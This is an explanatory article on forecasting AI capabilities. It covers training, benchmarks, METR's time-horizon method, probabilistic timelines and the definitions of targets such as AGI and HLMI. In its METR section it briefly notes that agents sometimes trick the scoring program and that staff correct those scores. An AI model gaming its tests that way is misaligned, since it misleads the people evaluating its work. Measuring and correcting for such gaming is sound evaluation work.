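# Forecasting AI Capabilities over the Next Decade: Methods, Evidence and Uncertainty

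## What AI forecasts are made from

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a future date, and how likely each outcome is. The most important systems here are general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which work with text, code and images and have many uses. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given date. Nobody can yet test the frontier models of 2036, so forecasts about them have to rely on how developers improve models, how researchers measure them, and the results of those measurements so far.

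### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple numerical units joined in layers. The strengths of the connections, or weights, determine the model's output for any given input, and training adjusts them to improve that output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with more than 100 expert contributors, describes this process.

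The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains a network on an immense quantity of text, often with images and audio as well. For text, the network predicts what comes next, and each wrong prediction leads to a small correction of its weights. This goes on for weeks or months across tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A network can hardly get good at predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook without learning a fair amount of chemistry. Larger networks, more text and more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) make the predictions better, and for most of the past decade, gains in AI capabilities came from these improvements.

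After pretraining, the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning. The developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and the training algorithm changes the weights so that whatever led to correct attempts becomes more likely. Pretraining mostly teaches a model to imitate what people have written, but during reinforcement learning it can discover and retain methods that nobody wrote down for it. Forecasters distinguish verifiable tasks, which have a quick automatic check, from judgement tasks, such as choosing a research direction, which don't. Developers find reinforcement learning much harder to apply to judgement tasks.

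A trained model can also do better by computing for longer before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", and can drop a bad idea partway through. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and then generated a justification for it. A model that used reasoning steps listed a pencil and a candle, rejected both, and answered "coffee bean".

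Last, developers give the model a memory, a web browser, a code editor, and a loop that lets it act, check the result and act again. This surrounding software, called "scaffolding" or a "harness", turns the model into an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. Performance can improve a lot even when the model itself stays the same. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), Benaich's *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026) describes how GLM-5.1, with its weights frozen, went from 52.5% to 65.5% on 100 programming tasks when its tools, context and feedback changed.

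AI progress has several drivers, so it can continue even if one of them stalls. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisits a March 2025 argument that all four drivers would keep working through 2028, as they had up to October 2026.

### Scores, ceilings and growth rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with each other and with last year's. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Two models that both score 98% may still differ a good deal on harder problems, which the benchmark doesn't include. Scores can rise quickly. According to Todd, the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. GPQA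 Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was still among the key benchmarks that Bengio and colleagues charted in February 2026. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, now lists it as a "legacy" test.

When models near the top score on a benchmark, researchers build a harder one. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 mathematical conjectures that were open as of August 2026. To score, a model must prove or disprove one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the older FrontierMath. Both scores are accurate, but a benchmark percentage mostly reflects how difficult its makers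 made the problems. A test on which models score near zero is about as uninformative as one on which they score near 100%, since it cannot separate the four models that solved nothing.

Scores also depend on test conditions. OpenAI's announcement reports a score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% on a semi-private set of tasks with a standard harness. A trend line that started with one of these figures and ended with the other would have a meaningless slope.

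Many of the quantities behind AI progress grow exponentially, meaning they multiply by the same factor in every equal period. For example, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. At that rate, if this year's figure is 1, the figures for the next three years are 5, 25 and 125. The doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double, is 12 months × log 2 / log 5, or a little over five months.

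On an ordinary chart, a quantity that grows by the same factor each year looks almost flat at first and then shoots up. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis represents multiplication by the same number, it forms a straight line. Forecasters like this because a straight line is easy to extend and a bend in it is easy to see. But extending the line also turns small errors in the growth rate into large errors in the forecast. Over ten years, fivefold annual growth multiplies the starting figure by about 9.8 million, while fourfold annual growth multiplies it by about 1.05 million, so a forecaster who mistook one rate for the other would be off by a factor of about nine.

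Thinking in ratios does not come naturally, even to people who do this often. Todd blames some forecasts that proved too slow on having missed that a jump from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, and not as one from 10% to 12%. (The rule only works for low scores. Nothing doubles from 60%.)

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI capabilities have advanced furthest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers within a day and found every step valid.

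The leading developers are close together in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, as of late October, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which statistically combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In six months, the best models had also gone from struggling to beat the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

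Models do less well at ordinary professional work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, with roughly the context a new employee would get and one attempt at each. The best did well at coding and data analysis, but none reliably met Epoch's standards, and they fell short in designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. One task was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may still be poor at deciding which experiment is worth running. One of the main disagreements among forecasts for the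 next ten years is how fast models are catching up in that kind of judgment.

### Dates with probabilities attached

"AI will do X in 2030" is a poor forecast because it leaves out how sure the forecaster is. A probabilistic forecast divides 100% among all the possible outcomes. These can be levels of capability at a fixed date, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2030, or possible dates for a fixed achievement. The table below uses invented numbers to show how someone at the start of 2026 might have forecast the date of an imaginary milestone.

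| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 83% |
| 2036–2045 | 10% | 93% |
| Later or never | 7% | |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027, though the forecaster sees a 70% chance that the year will end without the milestone. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls during 2029. The 10th percentile is the end of 2026 and the 90th is in the early 2040s, a range of about fifteen years. All of these figures describe the same forecast. The distribution is lopsided because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could be delayed for a very long time, so the mode comes before the median.

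The best-known forecast in the field caused this confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took it as a confident prediction of that year. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had said so at the start, in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. The post gives lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's mode as 2027 and his median as 2028, and puts other team members' medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. It describes the story as perhaps an "80th percentile fast" future.

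The mix-up led several newspapers to misreport the group's new model. They compared its output, which came from median settings, with the old mode of 2027, and reported that the group had retreated from its forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares medians with medians. Kokotajlo's median for AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually everything moved from 2028, in April 2025, to December 2030, in January 2026. His forecast did move later, but measuring the change from 2027 overstates it by a year.

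### Trends, causal models and judgement

The probabilities in AI forecasts come from broadly three sources. The first is a measured trend, which a forecaster extends into the future. The second is a causal model, which starts from what drives progress, such as compute, data and research effort, and calculates what follows if those change. The third is the judgement of specialists or of people with a good record of forecasting other things, which can cover factors the other two leave out.

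In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in several ways when a company would prefer an AI working on its own to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Extending a trend in the models' research skill gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the settings. Extending the speed-up that AI developers' staff report in their own work gave mid-2028. Their causal model, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched recent estimates of that speed-up. Their overall judgement was some time in 2027.

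The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the research-skill trend and the filtered model both rely on the same recent METR estimate of how fast progress at Anthropic has become. If that estimate is wrong, both will be wrong. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the causal model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up of the size the team now infers.

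How much weight each source deserves depends on the task. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that trends work better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and that reasoning from causes works better for tasks it cannot do at all. When AI cannot do a task, its scores stay near zero, and extending them only predicts more scores near zero.

Erdil's own causal estimate shows both the appeal and the weakness of the alternative. The human brain is proof that some learning procedure for human-level intelligence exists, and evolution found it with a search of at most about 10^45 operations. By early 2025, AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations in total, and Erdil expected that figure to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. If the chance of success is spread evenly over the powers of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, a thousandfold increase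 covers three of the fifteen, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning, which gives a conservative estimate of a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. But the answer depends heavily on the upper bound, about which almost nobody knows anything. Lowering it to 10^40 raises the 20% to 30%.

### Why ten years is a long time

Today's kind of AI system did not exist ten years ago. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design used in nearly all of today's frontier models, in 2017. Erdil reproduces a table from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng on what AI could and could not do, and it has no entry for question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics. Someone who carefully extended every row of that table to 2026 would have missed most of what people now use AI for.

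Economists made the same kind of mistake with more formal tools. Frey and Osborne's influential 2013 study assumed that a computer could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. Within a few years, neural networks were learning tasks from examples, including tasks for which nobody could write the rules. Experts have also misjudged much shorter horizons. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematics problems that require novel insight, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came nine months later.

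All of these misses were underestimates, and Erdil concludes that we should expect the next decade to bring changes as large as the last. That seems a reasonable default, though the next forecasts will not necessarily be too low as well. Bengio and colleagues also give a counterexample from aviation, where the speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots.

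## Choosing what to predict

Whether a forecast proves too early or too late depends on how the predicted event is defined. "Human-level AI by 2035" could come true on one sensible reading and fail on another. An October 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how far apart the readings can be.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The team asked 1,714 respondents about tasks and 774 about jobs. The task question was when there would be "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The job question was when there would be full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than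 human workers. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and both excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

The pooled answers to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, a gap of 69 years. This is odd because machines that beat people at every task would beat them at all the tasks that make up each job, so full automation of labour should arrive with HLMI or soon after. Earlier surveys also showed a large gap, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

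The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) examined in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so the statistics did not create it either. Among respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation of labour. Among those asked for the chance by fixed dates, the median was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of full automation of labour within 50. The format of the question also matters. Grace and colleagues calculated an HLMI forecast of 17 years from respondents who gave years and 34 years from those who gave probabilities.

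Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between tasks and jobs. If both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers. But the questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. That difference seems too small to explain a 50-year gap, unless many respondents thought such a disruption likely. Respondents asked about full automation also first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last automated. Thinking of the hardest case probably led them to give later dates for "all jobs", and the HLMI group was not asked to think of the hardest task.

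The survey's preprint, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives two more possible explanations. People may picture physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks, or they may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. The respondents' examples count somewhat against the first explanation. When asked which jobs would be automated last, they most often gave answers in the category "Computer and Mathematical" (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Careless drafting is unlikely to be the cause, since the team had test respondents think aloud as they took the survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A survey that asked about full automation without the questions that lead up to it would help to separate these explanations.

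Whichever is right, most respondents probably had no settled date in mind for "machines outperform humans" and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind. A date from the survey is therefore hard to interpret without the question that produced it. Readers usually get only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date, of which six gave only the earlier HLMI date and one gave both. Adamczewski's remedy is to pool the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling makes it harder to pick the date one likes, but combining two incompatible answers may produce a forecast that nobody holds.

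### The main targets

The table lists the targets that appear most often in AI forecasts.

| Target | Meaning | Main users | How one would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A model reaches a given score on a fixed set of tasks | Developers, Epoch AI | Run the test under stated conditions |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in human expert working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80% | METR | Run the model on tasks with known human completion times |
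| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading company would sooner give up its human software engineers than its use of AI for coding | AI Futures Project | Infer it from company behaviour, since no company faces the choice |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer AI on its own to a team of the best human researchers working without AI | AI Futures Project | Infer it, or compare the two in trials |
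| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project | Try it on a broad sample of remote jobs |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No agreed meaning; often AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people | OpenAI, journalists, policymakers | Depends on the definition |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI Impacts | Compare machines and workers on every kind of task, physical ones included |
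| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every job better and more cheaply than workers | AI Impacts | Compare them job by job; employment figures would not settle it |

Benchmark scores and time horizons are easy to check, but few people outside the field care about them for their own sake. Full automation of labour would matter to everyone but would be very hard to verify. The AI Futures Project's milestones are easier to verify than full automation and matter to more people than benchmark scores or time horizons do.

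The AI Futures Project's definition of Automated Coder shows the difficulty. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it by whom a company would rather lay off. A reader of the project's blog objected that no company faces this decision, and that either choice might ruin the company. There is also a long stretch between "losing our engineers would be a catastrophe" and "we have already let them go", and it isn't clear which point on it counts. One of the forecasters conceded the weaknesses but replied that the alternatives had all seemed worse. Another reader suggested comparing a company's AI spending with its payroll. Anyone with the accounts could check that, but the result would also change with the price of AI, even if its capabilities stayed the same.

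AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines its milestones more strictly in its footnotes. An Automated Coder, working alone with 5% of an AI company's computing power, must be as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher, using 1% of the computing power, must also match a staff whose members are all as good as the company's best researchers at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A TED-AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once.

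Another reader complained that "virtually all" is useless without a number, because the last few per cent may be by far the hardest. The 95% figure partly addresses this, but people tend to omit it when they use the term. In their November 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI as AI that can automate "all white-collar work", which is a higher bar if the last 5% of jobs are the hardest to automate.

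Milestones also change between forecasts. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* used a "superhuman coder". To meet that definition, a company had to be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it had human researchers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Automated Coder is a less demanding milestone, so the gap between an old date for a superhuman coder and a new date for Automated Coder reflects the change in milestone as well as any change in the forecasters' views.

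Forecasters who agree on a definition can still disagree about what would satisfy it. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs was one year of human work, while Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland attributed the gap partly to how they count the hours when many people work on a task in parallel, and partly to how reliable they think the AI must be. In their model, switching from one figure to the other moved the date by only 14 months, because time horizons are growing very fast by then. If growth were slower, the same disagreement would move the date much more.

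### One name, several meanings

"AGI" causes the most confusion of any of these terms, and the AI Futures Project has largely stopped using it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found eight definitions in use for AGI and related terms. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify which work or how much of it. Another definition scores AI against a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Others require AI that can automate AI research, do original science or pursue complex goals without being told how. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The other two are HLMI and TED-AI.

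Sarma and colleagues use inconsistent definitions. In their summary, HLMI means outperforming humans at every task, as in the AI Impacts survey. In their chapter on definitions, it only has to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and they later use this weaker definition when reporting the AI Impacts results. They also write that full automation of labour requires deployment, although the survey question was only about feasibility. Language models wrote most of the review's prose, and Sarma and colleagues list conflated concepts among the errors they had to correct in the drafts.

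The weaker wording comes from an earlier survey, carried out in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Its respondents' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was between 2040 and 2050, close to the 2047 of the 2023 survey. But the 2023 survey used a stricter definition, under which machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than people, rather than most professions as well as a typical person. Unless the two groups of respondents were very different, experts had come to expect considerably faster progress.

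Definitions affect decisions as well as forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. They also note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so agreeing on a definition would not end the disagreement.

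### Tests, work, use and the economy

A forecast can be about an AI's test results, its performance at work, its adoption or its economic effects, and being right about one does not make it right about the next. Suppose an AI settles 95 of 100 sample insurance claims correctly in a test. At work, it would have to handle unreadable scans and customers who change their story, and someone would have to catch its mistakes. Even if it worked well, most insurers might not use it for years. If they all did, the effect on employment or economic growth might still be too small to see.

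*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI models will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based job tasks by 2030 if the recent trend holds. The forecast is based on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on over 6,000 tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. Success means "minimally sufficient" quality on a single task. If a piece of work needs ten such tasks in a row and failures are independent, a model with an 88% success rate would get through all ten only 28% of the time, and one with a 97% rate would do so 74% of the time. The study does not forecast that AI will do nine-tenths of office work by 2030, which would also require AI to be reliable and widely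 used.

The delay between these stages varies widely. Sarma and colleagues point out that productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. They add that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

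### Writing a question that someone can settle

Someone who says "AI will match human researchers soon" can defend the claim whatever happens. The first step in turning it into a forecast is to replace "soon" with a date, such as "by 31 December 2029".

A forecast of when AI will "match human researchers" must specify a task and a comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) cites a pilot study in which forecasters considered a world where AI does better than human researchers on month-long research projects. That description is much more precise, but it doesn't specify which projects, which researchers or whether the researchers can use AI. The organisers of a forecast could specify these details by commissioning 40 new machine-learning projects, each about a month's work for an experienced researcher. For each project, one such researcher would work without AI and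 an AI would work without human help, with the same budget for experiments.

Forecasters also need to know how the reports will be judged. Three senior researchers could read each pair without knowing which is which, and vote for the better one. The question should then specify whether forecasters are predicting the chance that a report wins a majority or its share of the votes. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a post about an expert survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, originally presented 23% as the chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. Experts had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match. Someone could be certain that 23% will choose it and still give it almost no chance of winning a majority. The institute corrected the wording after a reader complained.

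Because luck affects each vote, an AI exactly as good as the researchers would reach a pass mark of 20 wins in 40 comparisons only 56% of the time. With a pass mark of 16, it would pass 92% of the time, and an AI that would win only 30% of comparisons in the long run would pass about 12% of the time.

That leaves the doubtful cases. If nobody runs the trial, counting that as a "no" would turn the question into a forecast about research funding, so it is better to cancel it. Developers often have stronger models than they have released, so the rules must say whether those count. A concrete question will still be narrower than the claim it came from. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes dates on forecasting platforms too early as estimates of AGI, because a narrow target is easier to hit. A full version might read:

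> By 31 December 2029, will a panel of three senior researchers prefer an AI's report to a human researcher's on at least 16 of 40 new, month-long machine-learning projects? The panel judges blind and decides by majority vote. The human researchers work without AI, the AI works without human help, and both have the same budget for experiments. Unreleased models count if their developers submit them. If either side had access to an existing solution, the organisers replace the project. If the panel cannot choose between two reports, the human wins. If nobody completes the trial by the deadline, the organisers cancel the question without scoring any forecasts.

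## Measuring capability on a scale that can be extended

A forecast for 2036 needs a measure that can keep rising for ten years, but a benchmark percentage can't go above 100%. If the best FrontierMath score had kept rising at its 2026 rate, it would have passed 100% in October. An S-shaped curve that levels off just below 100% avoids impossible scores, but it predicts only that models in 2036 will do about as well on FrontierMath as they do now. Switching to a harder benchmark brings scores back down towards zero, but the percentages alone don't show how the new scores compare with the old ones.

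Equal differences in percentage scores also don't always represent equal differences in capability. As Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, someone who answers six of ten maths questions correctly isn't 50% better at maths than someone who answers four. The two extra questions could be easy or very hard.

Researchers have built two measures to avoid these problems. METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, which has no upper limit. A capability index statistically combines many benchmarks, so that new tests can extend the scale when old ones saturate.

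### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a function or train a small model. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task usually gets about four attempts. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no reliable times and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*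 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Next, METR gives the AI model a set of tools and runs the resulting agent six times on each task. Staff check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and correct those scores. That leaves a long list of successes and failures on tasks of known human length, to which METR fits a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task, in minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% time horizon is t = 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

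The results below are invented, for a model that has made 60 runs at each of five task lengths.

| Human time | Successful runs out of 60 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 57 | 95% | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 48 | 80% | 81% |
| 64 minutes | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 12 | 20% | 19% |
| 1,024 minutes | 3 | 5% | 5% |

The best fit has α = 4.30 and β = 0.717. This gives a 50% time horizon of 2^(4.30/0.717) = 2^6, or 64 minutes, and an 80% time horizon of about 17 minutes.

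A curve with only two parameters cannot fit the short tasks and the long tasks separately. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says this is why the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% one. Lewis reports that changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. Because the curve cannot fit the short tasks separately, the extra successes make all of it steeper, and it drops to 50% sooner.

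A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though people often misread it as the time the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the runs had been independent. Running one task six times therefore gives much less information about the agent than running six different tasks once each.

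The hours also represent how long someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, would take to do one coherent piece of work with clear instructions. An employee who already knows the code might need much less time.

### From seven months to less than four

METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date. METR calculates the horizons without using these dates, so the method does not force the points onto a line. The slope of a line fitted to the points gives the doubling time, and METR's estimate of it has shortened as the test suite and the period covered have changed.

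| Test suite | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (March 2025), 170 tasks | 2019–2025 | 196 days, or about 7 months in METR's rounding | 3.6-fold |
| 1.0 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| 1.1 (January 2026), 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days, or 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 suite | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

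Only about half of the drop in doubling time from 196 days to 131 comes from looking at a more recent period, so not all of it is evidence of acceleration. Starting the trend in 2023 rather than 2019 shortens the doubling time by 31 days on the old suite, and changing to the new suite shortens it by another 34, even though most of the models are the same. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The confidence intervals for the two doubling times, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap considerably.

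Version 1.1 also had too few hard tasks almost as soon as it appeared. METR had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated. When a model succeeds at almost every task, the few remaining tasks determine where its curve crosses 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

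Small technical choices also start to matter at that point. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that discourages extreme values in the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

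The suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 extends the range of tasks. According to Newsroom America, it includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, and METR also tested some judgement tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra and other recent models at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. These figures fit the older ones reasonably well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, which would grow to about 50 hours in a year if it doubled every 3.6 months.

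### Errors in the human times

Any errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact, affect all of these horizons. The times are uncertain because METR leaves out failed human attempts, often has only a few successful ones, and uses estimates for tasks that no person completed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included.

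The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, presumably because a task that some people fail takes a typical person longer than the successful attempts suggest. METR suspects an error in the other direction, because its contractors know less about each task than professionals who do similar work in their jobs.

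An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the trend line moves up or down but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. At the latest rate, that shifts the date when horizons are forecast to reach a month by a little over four months, which is a small error in a ten-year forecast.

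An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend. If METR's strongest contractors did the hardest tasks, their times would understate how long an ordinary expert needs. The best models' measured horizons would then be too low, and the real doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. Estimated times create a similar risk. If engineers tend to guess that a three-day job will take a week, the newest models will look better than they are.

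### Does twice as long mean equally harder?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a curve that was the same for every system but could rise faster at some values of t than at others.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For AI, a half-hour task in METR's suite is barely harder than a two-minute one. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

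To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to about four-fifths of the task families and used it to predict the results on the rest. It was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range that includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o. METR's trend since 2023 starts with that generation of models, so the first part of the rise probably reflects less improvement than the chart suggests.

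Nguyen and Fithian's method also estimates each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates are almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of models' ability on these tasks, even where the hours on its axis are wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty should stay roughly straight for longer tasks. The leading models' horizons are now about a working week, so forecasts depend on a part of the scale that Nguyen and Fithian could not check. If another flat stretch begins at 40 hours, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the models. If the curve gets steeper there, horizons could stall even while the models keep improving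 at the same rate.

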